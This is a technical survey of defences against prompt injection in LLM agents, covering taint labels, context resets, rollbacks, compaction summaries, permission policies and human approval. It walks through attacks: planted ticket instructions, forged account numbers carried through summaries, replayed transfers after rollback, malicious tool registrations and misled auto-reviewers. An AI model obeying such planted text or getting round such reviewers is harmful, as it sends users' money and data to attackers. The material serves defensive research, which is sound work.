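A branch can affect the main session even if it returns nothing. A stranger could write a ticket that keeps the branch busy until it times out, and the main session might respond to the failure by doing something else. LIO has the same problem with subcomputations that never finish. *Addressing Covert Termination and Timing Channels in Concurrent Information Flow Systems* (2012) describes this kind of leak as slow in sequential programs but more dangerous in concurrent ones, so an agent that runs many branches at once would be more exposed. Kravchenko and colleagues leave timing channels out of their proofs.

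Finally, a branch can store a stranger's text where the main session will later read it. If the branch copies part of the ticket into an internal note, and the tool that reads notes labels them all as trusted, the main session could open the note and follow the stranger's instructions with its full powers. To prevent this, the company has to store the branch's label with the note or stop tainted branches from writing notes.

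## Does a fresh start or a rollback remove the taint?

A branch keeps the ticket out of the support agent's main session only if the branch opens before the agent reads the ticket. If the ticket is already in the history, the program can start a new session or roll back to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the session from before the ticket arrived. Either step can lower the context label without anyone endorsing the ticket, because the label covers only what the model currently reads.

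An empty history has the lowest possible label, but the agent needs at least the staff member's request to do any work. Adding a single item that the ticket influenced taints the history again, and if that item has the wrong label, the taint goes unnoticed.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties of an agent:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
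- It can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in one session. If it needs all three, it must either start a new session with a fresh context window or work under supervision, such as human approval. The list resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its last property is broader, covering refunds as well as leaks.

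The support agent needs all three to complete its task, but it could read and file the ticket in one session, then look up the order and issue the refund in a new session that doesn't include the ticket.

Meta also allows some changes within a session. For example, an agent can browse the web and send requests to any site, then lose its ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems. The switch works in only one direction because the web pages stay in the history. The support agent could use it to move from answering public tickets to looking up orders, but not to issuing refunds.

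The rule doesn't specify what the new session may load. Meta's hypothetical coding agent filters every data source in its context by author, and a person reviews the sources that the filter wrongly excludes. Without such a filter, the new session could open the ticket again.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* also lets a contaminated agent regain its powers through a context reset. The reset works only if the program itself writes the new session's opening message. If the tainted model writes a handover note, the note needs the label U because the ticket's author may have influenced it.

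### Clean-room recovery

*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding what the new context may contain. Its system, ESC-CR, protects a coding agent that receives messages from a planner. An attacker can alter a message so that it contains both a detail the coding agent needs and an instruction to send the results elsewhere.

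1. The program lists the effects the code may have, using only the user's task, trusted records and the company's policy.
2. The coder reads the message and writes some code. An ordinary program releases the code only if it works and all its detected effects are on the list.
3. If the check fails, the program marks the rejected code and the messages behind it as tainted, along with everything it has recorded as derived from them. If it can't tell which message was responsible, it marks every untrusted message the coder could see.
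4. The program builds a new context from the task, the list of permitted effects, a category for the rejection, and any claims from the message that the trusted records confirm.
5. The coder tries again, and the new code has to pass the same check.

Step 4 admits only listed items, so it doesn't depend on step 3 finding everything. A note the coder made from the message stays out of the new context even if nobody recorded the note's source.

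A confirmed claim enters the new context in the wording of the trusted records. Suppose the ticket names order 5512, and the company's database shows that the order belongs to customer 77. The new context would get the database's record and none of the ticket's text, but the ticket's author would still have chosen which record to bring in.

Xu, Fan and colleagues compared ESC-CR with simpler ways to try again. These are the shares of 164 short programming tasks that each model completed safely under attack, with at most two attempts and one planner:

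| What the model works from when it retries | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacked message and the rejected code | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| No planner message | 84.1% | 71.3% | 30.5% |
| The trusted task | 85.4% | 72.0% | 34.8% |
| ESC-CR's rebuilt context | 82.9% | 70.1% | 38.4% |

Retrying in the old context almost never worked. But these tasks don't require anything from the planner, so discarding its message did about as well as ESC-CR.

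ESC-CR helped more on tasks where the coder needed a detail from the message. Across six combinations of model and team layout, agents completed 14.5% to 46.5% of these tasks safely when the program dropped the whole message, and 20.5% to 63% with ESC-CR. The gains ranged from 2 to 44.5 percentage points. However, the benchmark supplies the correct value of each missing detail in the trusted records. A customer's description of a software fault usually exists only in the ticket, and ESC-CR would discard it.

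The results on AgentDojo are harder to interpret. ESC-CR completed 1,607 of 2,240 attacked runs safely, and no attack succeeded. But with no attack, the undefended agent completed only 9 of 120 tasks, compared with 88 for ESC-CR. This makes the undefended agent a poor baseline for measuring how much recovery reduces task completion.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from Agent-Sentry, keeps more of the session. It removes the part of a tool result that it identifies as the source of an attack, has the model revise its next action, and continues without a rollback. This avoids redoing work, but any injected instruction it misses stays in the history. Clean-room recovery leaves out untrusted text even if no attack has been detected in it.

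### Restoring tools on the next turn

*Taint-Triggered Turn-Scoped Tool Downgrade with Attachment-to-Execution Provenance Audit* (Assuncao, 2026) describes a much quicker way to restore privileges. When a user adds an untrusted attachment, the agent can't write files, edit files or run commands during that turn. It automatically gets those tools back on the next turn that has no new attachment. The attachment stays in the history, inside an envelope with an instruction to treat it as data, and the program reapplies this envelope whenever it reloads the history.

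Suppose the staff member attaches the ticket and asks for a summary. The ticket contains a sentence saying that refunds for this customer go to a different account. The refund tool is off, so nothing happens. On the next turn, the staff member writes "now refund the last order". This turn has no attachment, so the tool is back on, and the model reads the planted sentence together with the request. The context label is still U, and the first check would block the refund.

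The restriction therefore stops only attacks that take effect immediately. An attacker who knows the design can write an instruction for the agent to follow at the next request.

The envelope might reduce the risk, but Ye and colleagues found that style outweighs role tags, so there is little reason to rely on it. There is also some evidence that planted instructions last. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B still followed planted instructions and preferences ten turns later in all ten trials, though it corrected planted facts. Wang placed some of the injections in the system prompt, where they probably had more influence than they would in an attachment.

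The design would be safer if the program restored the tools only after removing the attachment and everything the model wrote after reading it. This would amount to a context reset covering one turn. Assuncao also has the program save attachment identifiers with each tool call, which helps investigators trace a bad action to the file that may have caused it.

### What survives a reset

Even a new history can pick up untrusted text again if the agent saved it. In *ElephantAgent*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to read a software package's release advisory that contained a planted notice. In all ten trials without their defence, the notice was still in the agent's saved state afterwards. A later session that loads this state would read the notice again.

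Documents can carry taint in the same way. For example, a discarded branch might leave behind a tainted internal note. Summaries can carry taint too, because a model may reword an instruction but still preserve it.

Tool registrations are easier to overlook because they may contain no suspicious text. Wang points out that a tool stays registered under its name until something removes it, and that event subscriptions and saved program state can also outlast a session. Suppose the support agent can install extensions, and the ticket leads it to install one that registers itself as the refund tool. A new session with a clean history would then call the attacker's code when it issued an ordinary refund.

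In Wang's experiments, contamination disappeared when Wang removed the link between names and handlers. Ordinary performance measures might not reveal the contamination, though, because across 6,000 runs agents completed 74% to 75% of tasks with or without the persistent state.

### MemLineage's persistent labels

*MemLineage* attaches a signed label to each item in an agent's long-term memory. The labels run from 0 to 3: trusted, derived from trusted items, derived from untrusted items, and external. When the model writes a new item *c*, the program records which earlier items were in its context and gives each of these parents *p* a weight *w*(*p*, *c*) for how much it influenced the new item. The label is then

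ℓ(*c*) = max ℓ(*p*), over the parents with *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold. Before a sensitive action, the program checks the labels of the memories that the call's arguments draw on, and can refuse the call if any of them is at level 2 or 3. The agent can still use those memories for harmless work.

One test used two sessions. In the first, the agent summarised an outside company's document and saved the summary to memory under the user's signature. In the second, it retrieved only the summary and tried to send an email. A system that checked only signatures treated the summary as trusted and allowed the email. MemLineage kept the summary's link to the outside document and blocked the email. In live trials with GPT-5.3 Codex, the agent took the sensitive action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none with MemLineage. With so few runs, the true rate under MemLineage could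 be as high as 16%.

MemLineage's weak point is its weights, because it labels a new item trusted if no parent's weight exceeds the threshold. Suppose an agent summarises a stranger's document, then repeatedly summarises the latest summary, and the estimated weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the first four summaries inherit the untrusted label, but the fifth is labelled trusted. An attacker could get the same result sooner by manipulating the model that estimates the weights into scoring every parent low.

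A company can avoid this by giving every parent a weight of 1, though this also labels some unaffected memories as untrusted. It can also change the default so that an item with no strong parent counts as untrusted.

MemLineage can sometimes repair a blocked call by replacing an untrusted argument with a value from a trusted source. On six banking cases from AgentDojo, it completed five of the user's tasks with this repair and four when it only blocked calls. But the trusted values came from the benchmark's own answers, so the test shows only how useful a reliable record of such values would be if one were available.

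Signatures also don't protect against an attacker who restores an old copy of the memory. In one of Jin and colleagues' attacks, an organisation's memory file recorded the approval of an outside review service, and a later version recorded that the approval was withdrawn. The attacker restored the first version, and the agent sent confidential code to the service in all ten trials with MemLineage. The old signatures were still valid because they had been rolled back with the file. The attack requires writing directly to storage, which MemLineage's designers assume an attacker cannot do.

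ElephantAgent keeps a record of the latest approved state on separate trusted hardware, so it detected every such rollback. It also restored the last clean state after the planted advisory in all ten trials. Someone still has to work out which saved state was the last clean one for this kind of recovery.

### Rollbacks that repeat or revive actions

The history of a checkpoint from before the ticket doesn't include the ticket, so the checkpoint's lower label is correct. But restoring it, like discarding a branch, doesn't undo anything the agent has already written to its environment. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives the same warning.

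In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) identify five ways this mismatch can make a restored agent unsafe. They ran 347 tasks on each of five agent systems and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint in each of the 1,735 runs. The examples here apply their categories to the support agent.

| Problem | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The history goes back, but a note copied from the ticket remains | 67.2% |
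| Saved parts come from different moments | The label goes back to trusted, but the ticket stays in the history | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | The staff member may no longer issue refunds | 11.4% |
| A repeated step has a different result | The agent picks a different order | 67.7% |
| The checkpoint has no record of an outside action | The agent issues the refund again | 2.3% |

Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the task's outcome. That is a broad test, so these shares aren't rates of successful attacks. The last figure is probably too low for an agent that handles money, because few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services.

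Old verdicts can also become attached to the wrong object. Suppose a coding agent removes malware from a project, scans the result and records that it passed. If a rollback restores the infected files but leaves the agent's history unchanged, the agent still has a record of a passing scan, but that scan was of the cleaned files. The same could happen to an endorsement of an order number if the program stored "verified" without recording which number.

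A refund is worse, because the payment service doesn't roll back with the agent. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to a checkpoint just before a bank transfer that had already gone through. The agent made a second transfer in all ten trials, but in none of the ten trials without a restore. The bank was supposed to detect duplicates by their reference number, but the model generated a new number each time. An idempotency key therefore prevents the support agent from repeating a refund only if ordinary code creates the key and stores it outside the checkpoint.

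Changing when the agent saves its progress doesn't solve this either. Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows with payments, messages and other outside actions, then caused a failure between each action and its record. Recovery went wrong in 90 workflows when the agent acted first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it recorded the action first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. The outside service has to help, for example by detecting repeated requests.

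Rollback can give an agent back authority it has already used. Suppose a manager gives the support agent a single-use approval for one refund. If the agent issues the refund and is then rolled back to the moment of approval, it has an approval that looks unused. Zheng and colleagues tried this twice with a service that checked only the approval's signature, and it accepted both reused approvals. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected them.

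Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy called ACRFence, which logs every irreversible call. After a restore, it returns the logged response if the agent makes an equivalent call, and blocks a different call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. A language model decides whether two calls are equivalent, so it could make mistakes or be manipulated. They hadn't implemented ACRFence when they published the paper in March 2026.

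Authority can also expire while the agent is recovering. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rechecks permissions immediately before each action, whatever the agent assumed when planning. In scripted tests, the system rejected all 112 operations that relied on outdated authority.

They also keep each security requirement separate from the evidence that the agent has met it, so a required scan that fails is still required. Without enforcement, 41 of 249 completed runs lost a required protection after Ma and colleagues made a protective step fail, compared with 9 of 247 when the failure hit a random step. A new session could make the same mistake if its context doesn't include which checks are outstanding.

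### A checklist for the support session

An agent carries forward more than its conversation. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also count task lists, permissions, credentials, event triggers and commitments to outside parties as persistent state. They reviewed 435 works and found more attention to accumulating and retrieving state than to governing or recovering it. They call rollback the rarest capability.

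Suppose the support agent has read the ticket, set the component, looked up the order and had its refund request blocked. The company now wants to finish the refund in a new session.

| Item | Keep, relabel or drop? | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| The staff member's original request | Keep as trusted | Copy the exact words, but label any text pasted from the ticket as untrusted |
| The ticket, the model's later messages and the blocked refund request | Drop from the history | Store them for investigators where no session loads them automatically |
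| The order record | Drop | Look it up again, using the customer number from the staff member's request |
| An order number taken from the ticket | Drop, or relabel after a check | Endorse it only if a refund for any order that passes the check would be acceptable |
| Notes and documents written after the agent read the ticket | Relabel as untrusted | Save the label and the link to the ticket with each item |
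| Tools and event subscriptions added after the agent read the ticket | Drop | Restore the list from the company's own configuration |
| The log of completed actions and their idempotency keys | Keep | Store it outside the checkpoint and compare it with the services' own records |
| Approvals | Keep the record of used ones | Check unused ones again for the exact refund and the current permissions |
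| Outstanding security checks | Keep | Repeat a check if the thing it covered has changed |

The new session starts with the label (T, everyone). Looking up the order raises it to (T, support staff), and the refund then passes the integrity check. This works because the staff member asked to refund customer 77's last order, which the agent can find without the ticket. The program should save the order number when the request arrives, since "last order" could mean a different order after a delay. If the staff member had asked to refund whichever order the ticket mentions, the new session would need the order number from the ticket, and a reset can't make that number trusted.

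## What happens to taint when a long session is summarised?

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the program running a long session eventually has to shorten the history. It usually does this by compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier turns and the program replaces them with the summary. An OpenAI example for developers starts compaction at 200,000 tokens.

If the session is summarised after the support agent has read the ticket, the ticket's text disappears from the history, as it would in a reset. But the summary is tainted, like a handover note, because a model that had read the ticket wrote it.

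### The summary's label

The summary's label is the join of the labels of all the messages it replaces. The context label already includes this join, so it stays the same when the messages are summarised. In the support session, the summary gets the label (U, support staff), and the first check still blocks the refund.

As with a reset, compaction can safely lower the label only if the program leaves out the untrusted messages and everything the agent wrote after reading them. Microsoft's plan to lower labels during compaction would need a rule like this.

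Even a correct label doesn't record who said what. The staff member's request for a refund and the ticket's claim about a larger one may end up in adjacent sentences of the summary, under the same label. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, tested how often coding agents mistake planted text for the user's instructions. Five of the nine agents turn the conversation into one block of plain text before summarising it, and their summaries presented planted text as the user's instruction in 87% to 100% of trials. The other four keep each message's role in a separate field, and the attack never worked on them.

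### Permissions derived from the user's request

This confusion matters most for systems that base an agent's permissions on the user's request, and so don't have to withdraw them when the agent reads untrusted text.

In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads the request and the list of tools before any tool runs, and writes a policy that lists the permitted tools with conditions on their arguments. Ordinary code blocks every call that the policy doesn't allow. For the support request, the policy might let the agent set the component of ticket 4821 and refund an order to customer 77. The agent could still do both after reading the ticket, but it couldn't send a refund to a different account.

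The model can propose a new policy as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

For example, after the agent looks up an order, Progent can limit the refund to that order number. Any change that allows a new call needs approval. A logic solver checks each change, so a manipulated model can't disguise an expansion as a restriction. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the simulated approver accepted every expansion.

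*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also plans the expected sequence of calls. If the agent departs from the plan, DRIFT lets it read data, but a model has to judge whether any other call fits the user's intent. It also tries to find and mask planted instructions before they enter the history.

Progent's own integrations write one policy per session. If a staff member first asks the agent to file a ticket and later asks for a refund, that policy blocks the refund. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 60 sessions with two tasks each and no attacks. The agent completed the second task in 7 sessions (12%) with one fixed policy and in 41 (68%) with a new policy for each request. Fei and colleagues therefore modified Progent to write a policy for each request, and their attack results apply to this version.

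Commercial products also rely on the user's messages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in place of a person. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in tool results. This protection depends on user messages containing only what the user wrote.

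### Where the summary goes

Fei and colleagues recorded 1,108 automatic compactions, 100 in Claude Code and 1,008 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Every time, the program inserted the summary as a user message. The code of eight other products, including Gemini CLI, does the same. The Codex count is high because they set it to compact at only 15,000 tokens, but that shouldn't affect where the summary goes.

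Codex and Gemini CLI are also among the four agents that resisted Dabirsiaghi's attack. They keep the roles separate while the model summarises the session, but lose the distinction when they insert the summary.

Progent looks for the request in the latest user message. In Fei and colleagues' main example, a user asks a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because the user asked only a question. The summary then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and the next policy allows it.

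Progent was tested with the same summaries in two positions to check that position was the cause. When the summary was a user message, the new policy allowed the attacker's call in 17 of 30 banking runs. When the summary was a tool result, the new policy allowed the call in none of 28.

### The rent payment

An attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction. Fei and colleagues tested sessions that went as follows:

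1. The user gives the agent the landlord's account number and asks what a notice says.
2. The agent reads the notice, which an attacker has written. It gives a different account number as plain information.
3. The program compacts the session.
4. The user asks the agent to pay this month's rent.

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 wrote the summaries, using the prompts from Claude Code and Codex. GPT-4o and GPT-5.5 then wrote policies from each summary and from the user's original messages. The table shows how many policies allowed a payment to the attacker's account.

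| What the notice contained | GPT-4o, from the summary | GPT-5.5, from the summary | Either model, from the user's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change of account | 137 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| Only a field with the account number | 153 of 160 | 121 of 160 | 0 of 40 |
| An injected instruction | 0 of 160 | 0 of 160 | 0 of 40 |

Across the two forms without an instruction, the policies from the summaries allowed the payment in 91% of cases with GPT-4o and 59% with GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.4-mini then acted under these policies, it paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

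Ignoring the summary doesn't solve the problem. When the models wrote a policy from the final request alone, they didn't restrict the recipient in any session, because "pay this month's rent" doesn't include an account number. Removing account numbers from summaries has the same weakness. In other banking tests, 78 of the 410 policies written from summaries without the attacker's account number still allowed the transfer.

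### Why forged data gets through

The summarising models flagged the injected instruction as suspicious in all 159 summaries that kept the attacker's account number, but flagged the forged information in only 30 of 319. In tests with the prompts used in shipped products, policies named the attacker's account in 7 of 230 cases when the summary contained a warning and in 349 of 536 when it didn't.

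A planted instruction stands out because there is no reason for a genuine notice to contain instructions for an AI agent, but a forged account number looks like a real one. Fei and colleagues prove that this resemblance limits any system that can see only the text.

Let *t* be everything the system reads, including one record such as the notice. Let *P*ₗ be the probability distribution of *t* when a legitimate source wrote the record, and *P*ₐ the distribution when an attacker did. The system allows a payment to the account in the record with probability *p*ₗ in the first case and *p*ₐ in the second. Then

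*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ TV(*P*ₗ, *P*ₐ).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the texts are statistically identical and 1 if they are always distinguishable. If TV is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine notices, it must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the attacker copies the genuine format perfectly, the system accepts genuine and forged notices equally often.

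The limit holds because the system has no information about who wrote a text. Its probability of allowing the payment can depend only on the text, so the average probability can differ between the two cases only as much as the distributions of texts do. A system can always reach the limit by accepting exactly the texts that are more likely to come from a legitimate source. A better summarising prompt or a more capable model can approach the limit but can't exceed it.

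The theorem doesn't make the rent result inevitable. The user had already supplied the right account, and GPT-5.5 ignored the account in the notice more often than GPT-4o did. The bound restricts only the difference between *p*ₗ and *p*ₐ, so a system can also refuse both genuine and forged notices, as a policy based on the user's own messages does.

### The witnessed-request gate

Fei and colleagues' remedy gives the agent and the policy writer different inputs. The agent still reads the summary, while the policy writer reads only what the user wrote. They call the component that enforces this a witnessed-request gate. It works in three steps:

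1. When a user message arrives, the program attaches a message authentication code, a tag that nobody can produce without a secret key. The tag covers the exact text, the session and the message's number in the sequence.
2. At compaction, a trusted component copies all the user's messages unchanged and tags the complete, ordered list.
3. Before the model writes a new policy, the gate checks the tags, the order and the number of messages. If everything matches, it passes on the user's messages. Otherwise it installs an empty policy, which blocks every call.

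The tags on individual messages stop an attacker from inserting a forged one, and the tag on the list stops them from replaying an old request. If the staff member asks for a refund and then cancels it, the count stops an attacker from hiding the cancellation.

Fei and colleagues prove that the policy writer receives either exactly the user's messages or nothing, as long as the agent can't access the keys and counters. An attacker who tampers with the records can stop the agent from working but can't change what the policy allows. A user who pastes part of the ticket into a message would bypass the protection, as in the dual-LLM pattern.

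They tested it on 40 attacked AgentDojo episodes, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Source of the policy | What the agent read | Attacks completed | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest request only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| Gate | Summary as a user message | 0 | 13 |
| Gate | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| Gate | The user's messages only | 1 | 26 |
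| Original request, no compaction | Full history | 2 | 27 |

Zero attacks in 40 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 7%. Moving the summary to a tool result did almost as well as the gate here. The gate does better when the user gave an essential detail earlier, as in the rent test, where it blocked all 34 of the agent's attempts to pay the attacker.

The agent that read only the user's messages lost almost nothing compared with the full history. Its context is the same as a fresh session's, so its label starts at T. The other agents in the table remain tainted. For them, the gate limits which calls a manipulated model can make but doesn't make the model's decisions trustworthy, so the refund would still fail a strict integrity check.

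The gate also withstood eight attacks on its own records across 608 trials, and its checks take less than half a millisecond per request.

### When the user leaves a value to a document

The gate can't help if the user asks the agent to pay the rent "as the notice asks", because the right account isn't in the user's messages and the gate can't check whether the notice is genuine. In this version of the rent test, policies written from the user's messages allowed the attacker's account in none of 80 cases with GPT-4o and 8 of 80 with GPT-5.5. They would block a genuine change of account just as often, because the policy writer isn't given the notice.

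The policy writer may instead leave the recipient open. It did so in some AgentDojo episodes, where 5 or 6 of the 40 policies written through the gate still allowed the attacker's call while the agent read the summary. Progent can also add permissions after reading tool results. In the rent test, with additions approved automatically, it added permission for a payment to the attacker's account in 8 of 80 sessions before any compaction.

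The company can authenticate the document's source, for example with signed tool results, and the gate accepts text from tools the company has declared trusted. That might work for a landlord's payment portal, but it wouldn't work for the support agent if the staff member asked it to refund whichever order the ticket mentions, because a signature from the public tracker proves only that somebody posted the ticket.

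### Changes in Codex and Claude Code

In Codex, a reviewer decides whether an action may cross the boundary of the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent normally works. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer usually sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and relevant tool calls and results. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report that testers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands, and don't expect such a system to provide firm guarantees.

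OpenAI has since changed how the reviewer, called Guardian in the code, handles compaction. *Codex CLI v0.153.0-alpha.5 & alpha.6* (2026) describes a September update that preserves Guardian's record of approvals when Codex compacts or restarts a session. If the user rolls back past a compaction, Codex deletes the approvals saved with that compaction so they can't reappear in the restored session. On 15 October, OpenAI also began attributing compaction summaries to the assistant instead of the user.

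Fei and colleagues tested versions from before and after the October change. They edited saved summaries to include a false statement that the user wanted to pay the attacker, then submitted the payment for review. The older version approved 5 of 33 payments, and the newer version approved none. With unedited summaries, both versions approved 2 of 33 payments when the user had told the agent to follow a landlord's notice. Better attribution therefore doesn't remove the problem that arises when users let a document supply values.

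Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code on several plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Fei and colleagues didn't test whether auto mode's classifier treats a summary as the user's words. They examined what would happen if a company added its own authoriser, which can read the saved transcript before each tool call. If the authoriser takes the latest user message as the request, it will treat the summary as the request after every compaction.

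Claude Code marks summaries in the transcript, so the authoriser could skip them. In Fei and colleagues' tests, such a filter gave the authoriser the same input as the gate did when the records stayed inside one program. But the filter accepted old user messages that an attacker had replayed through a file the agent could edit, while the gate rejected them.

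## Who may restore privileges, and what should they approve?

Some actions stay blocked no matter how well the program manages the agent's history. If a staff member asks the support agent to refund whichever order the ticket mentions, the refund depends on text written by a stranger, and somebody has to decide whether to allow it. That person can approve that one refund, declare the ticket trustworthy, or lift the restrictions for the rest of the session.

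Whoever decides whether to restore privileges has to rely on the information they get. An attacker may be able to influence the question, the evidence, or the timing of the request.

### One call, one email or the whole session

In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten chores, and the user must give ten approvals if reading it taints the session. Their agent, Prudentia, can instead ask the user to endorse the email when the planner is about to read it. If the user agrees, the email's label changes from untrusted (U, *S*) to trusted (T, *S*), where *S* is the set of permitted readers. The context stays trusted, and the agent completes all ten chores without asking again.

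Suppose the email also contains an eleventh instruction, to send the user's private files to an outside address, and the user doesn't notice it. The endorsement covers the whole email, so the planner reads this instruction in a trusted context. If the planner follows it, the integrity check passes and the user gets no prompt. The confidentiality check doesn't stop the message, because Prudentia allows any outgoing message that passes either check. This rule, which Kolluri and colleagues describe as robust declassification, is robust only if no attacker has influenced the trusted context.

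| What the user approves | Decisions for ten chores | What happens if the planner obeys the eleventh instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Each call | 10 | The program asks about that call separately |
| The email | 1 | The call runs without a prompt |
| The whole session | 1 | The call runs without a prompt, as does any call that later untrusted text prompts |

Some products offer a limited version of session-wide approval. In Codex, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the session, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. This is narrower than lifting every restriction, but a staff member who approved refunds for the session would also approve any refund that text in a later ticket led the model to request.

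The user could instead approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about the plan. A quarantined model could turn the chores in the email into a list of exact calls, which the user would approve together. The list would show an eleventh call if the model had included one, and any call outside the list would need a new approval. This works only if the agent can fill in every argument before it starts.

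### How Prudentia chooses what to ask

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on FIDES, whose planner isn't given the policies that constrain it. Prudentia's tool descriptions state each tool's policy, and its planner tracks its own context label. The planner's instructions are to call a planning tool before reading a hidden variable. In that call, it gives a reason for reading the text and lists the expected next calls. It then either requests endorsement or accepts the taint.

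Accepting the taint requires one approval for each consequential call that follows, while endorsement requires one approval in total. Endorsement therefore reduces the number of approvals when more than one such call follows and adds an unnecessary one when none does. In one test, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a password-reset link from an email. Prudentia predicted no consequential calls, so it read the text without endorsement and finished the task with no approvals.

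These are the results on AgentDojo without attacks:

| Model | Completed with no approvals, FIDES → Prudentia | Approval load, FIDES → Prudentia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% → 42.5% | 7.8 → 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% → 59.1% | 18.8 → 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% → 59.4% | 36.8 → 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% → 72.7% | 41.3 → 7.3 |

The paper's headline figures come from o3-mini and o4-mini, which completed up to 9 percentage points more tasks with no approvals and had an approval load up to 1.9 times lower. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort gained almost 16 points and cut the load by a factor of 5.7. GPT-4o did worse on both measures than it had with FIDES. The design seems to need a model that can plan around labels, so current models may benefit more than these did. It also costs more than FIDES, roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much per task with GPT-4o.

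On WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack diverted it. An agent without label tracking needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals per task on average, and attacks diverted it in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. But the user in WASP only asks the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never has to read what strangers wrote. FIDES does about as well for the same reason. WASP therefore tests how well a system hides untrusted text from the planner, but it doesn't test endorsement.

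Neither benchmark tests whether users can endorse data safely. Kolluri and colleagues state that no attack succeeds against Prudentia on AgentDojo, but they assume that a person would review and stop any consequential call that came from an injection. After the user endorses an email, the program doesn't request approval for such a call, so the user can stop the attack only by finding the planted instruction while reading the email.

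Prudentia still leaves releases of private data to call-by-call approval, because whether a release is appropriate varies from call to call. For example, the support agent may send an order total to the customer who placed the order, but not post it publicly. A general declassification would permit both, whereas a request to approve one message can show the user who will receive it. The same objection applies less strongly to endorsement. A user may trust an email's list of chores but not the bank account number in it, yet endorsing the email makes both trusted for every later call.

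### APPA's single-call rulings

APPA never lets an approval relax a session's label. When a call fails a check, APPA can request a ruling from an authority, which may be a fixed rule, a person or a model. The authority rules on the exact call as APPA has written it out, including every argument. APPA then uses up the ruling and runs the call in a single step. A company can require several people to rule on the same call.

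The ruling does not change the context label, so if a manager approves one refund, the agent needs another ruling to issue a second. Opening a branch cancels any pending approval, so a branch can't use a ruling meant for the main session.

The company sets a mandate in advance for each authority, limiting what it may approve. For example, a mandate might let an authority approve messages only to certain recipients. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that a manipulated model can't forge a ruling, widen a mandate or change a call after its approval. If an attacker fools the authority, the harm is limited to one call that the mandate permits.

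The ruling can still be wrong. If the manager sees only a request to refund $40 for order 5512, they can't tell that the ticket's author chose that order. Ruling on one call at a time also doesn't reduce the number of decisions, so the email with ten chores would need ten.

A refusal can be too narrow in the same way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. This can feel like overreach if the user objected to the goal and not just to that call. OpenAI says that after a refusal in Codex, the agent is instructed not to seek the same outcome through a workaround. A user can overrule the refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the automatic reviewer checks the retry too.

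### Do people read what they approve?

Approving one call at a time protects the user only if someone examines each request. A 2013 field study of browser security warnings by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt found that many users heeded them, and that a warning's design strongly affected whether they did. Coding agents ask for permission much more often than browsers show warnings. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%.

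Most permission requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also tested dangerous requests by replacing one permission prompt in each session of a coding study with a clearly dangerous command. The 1,053 paid testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

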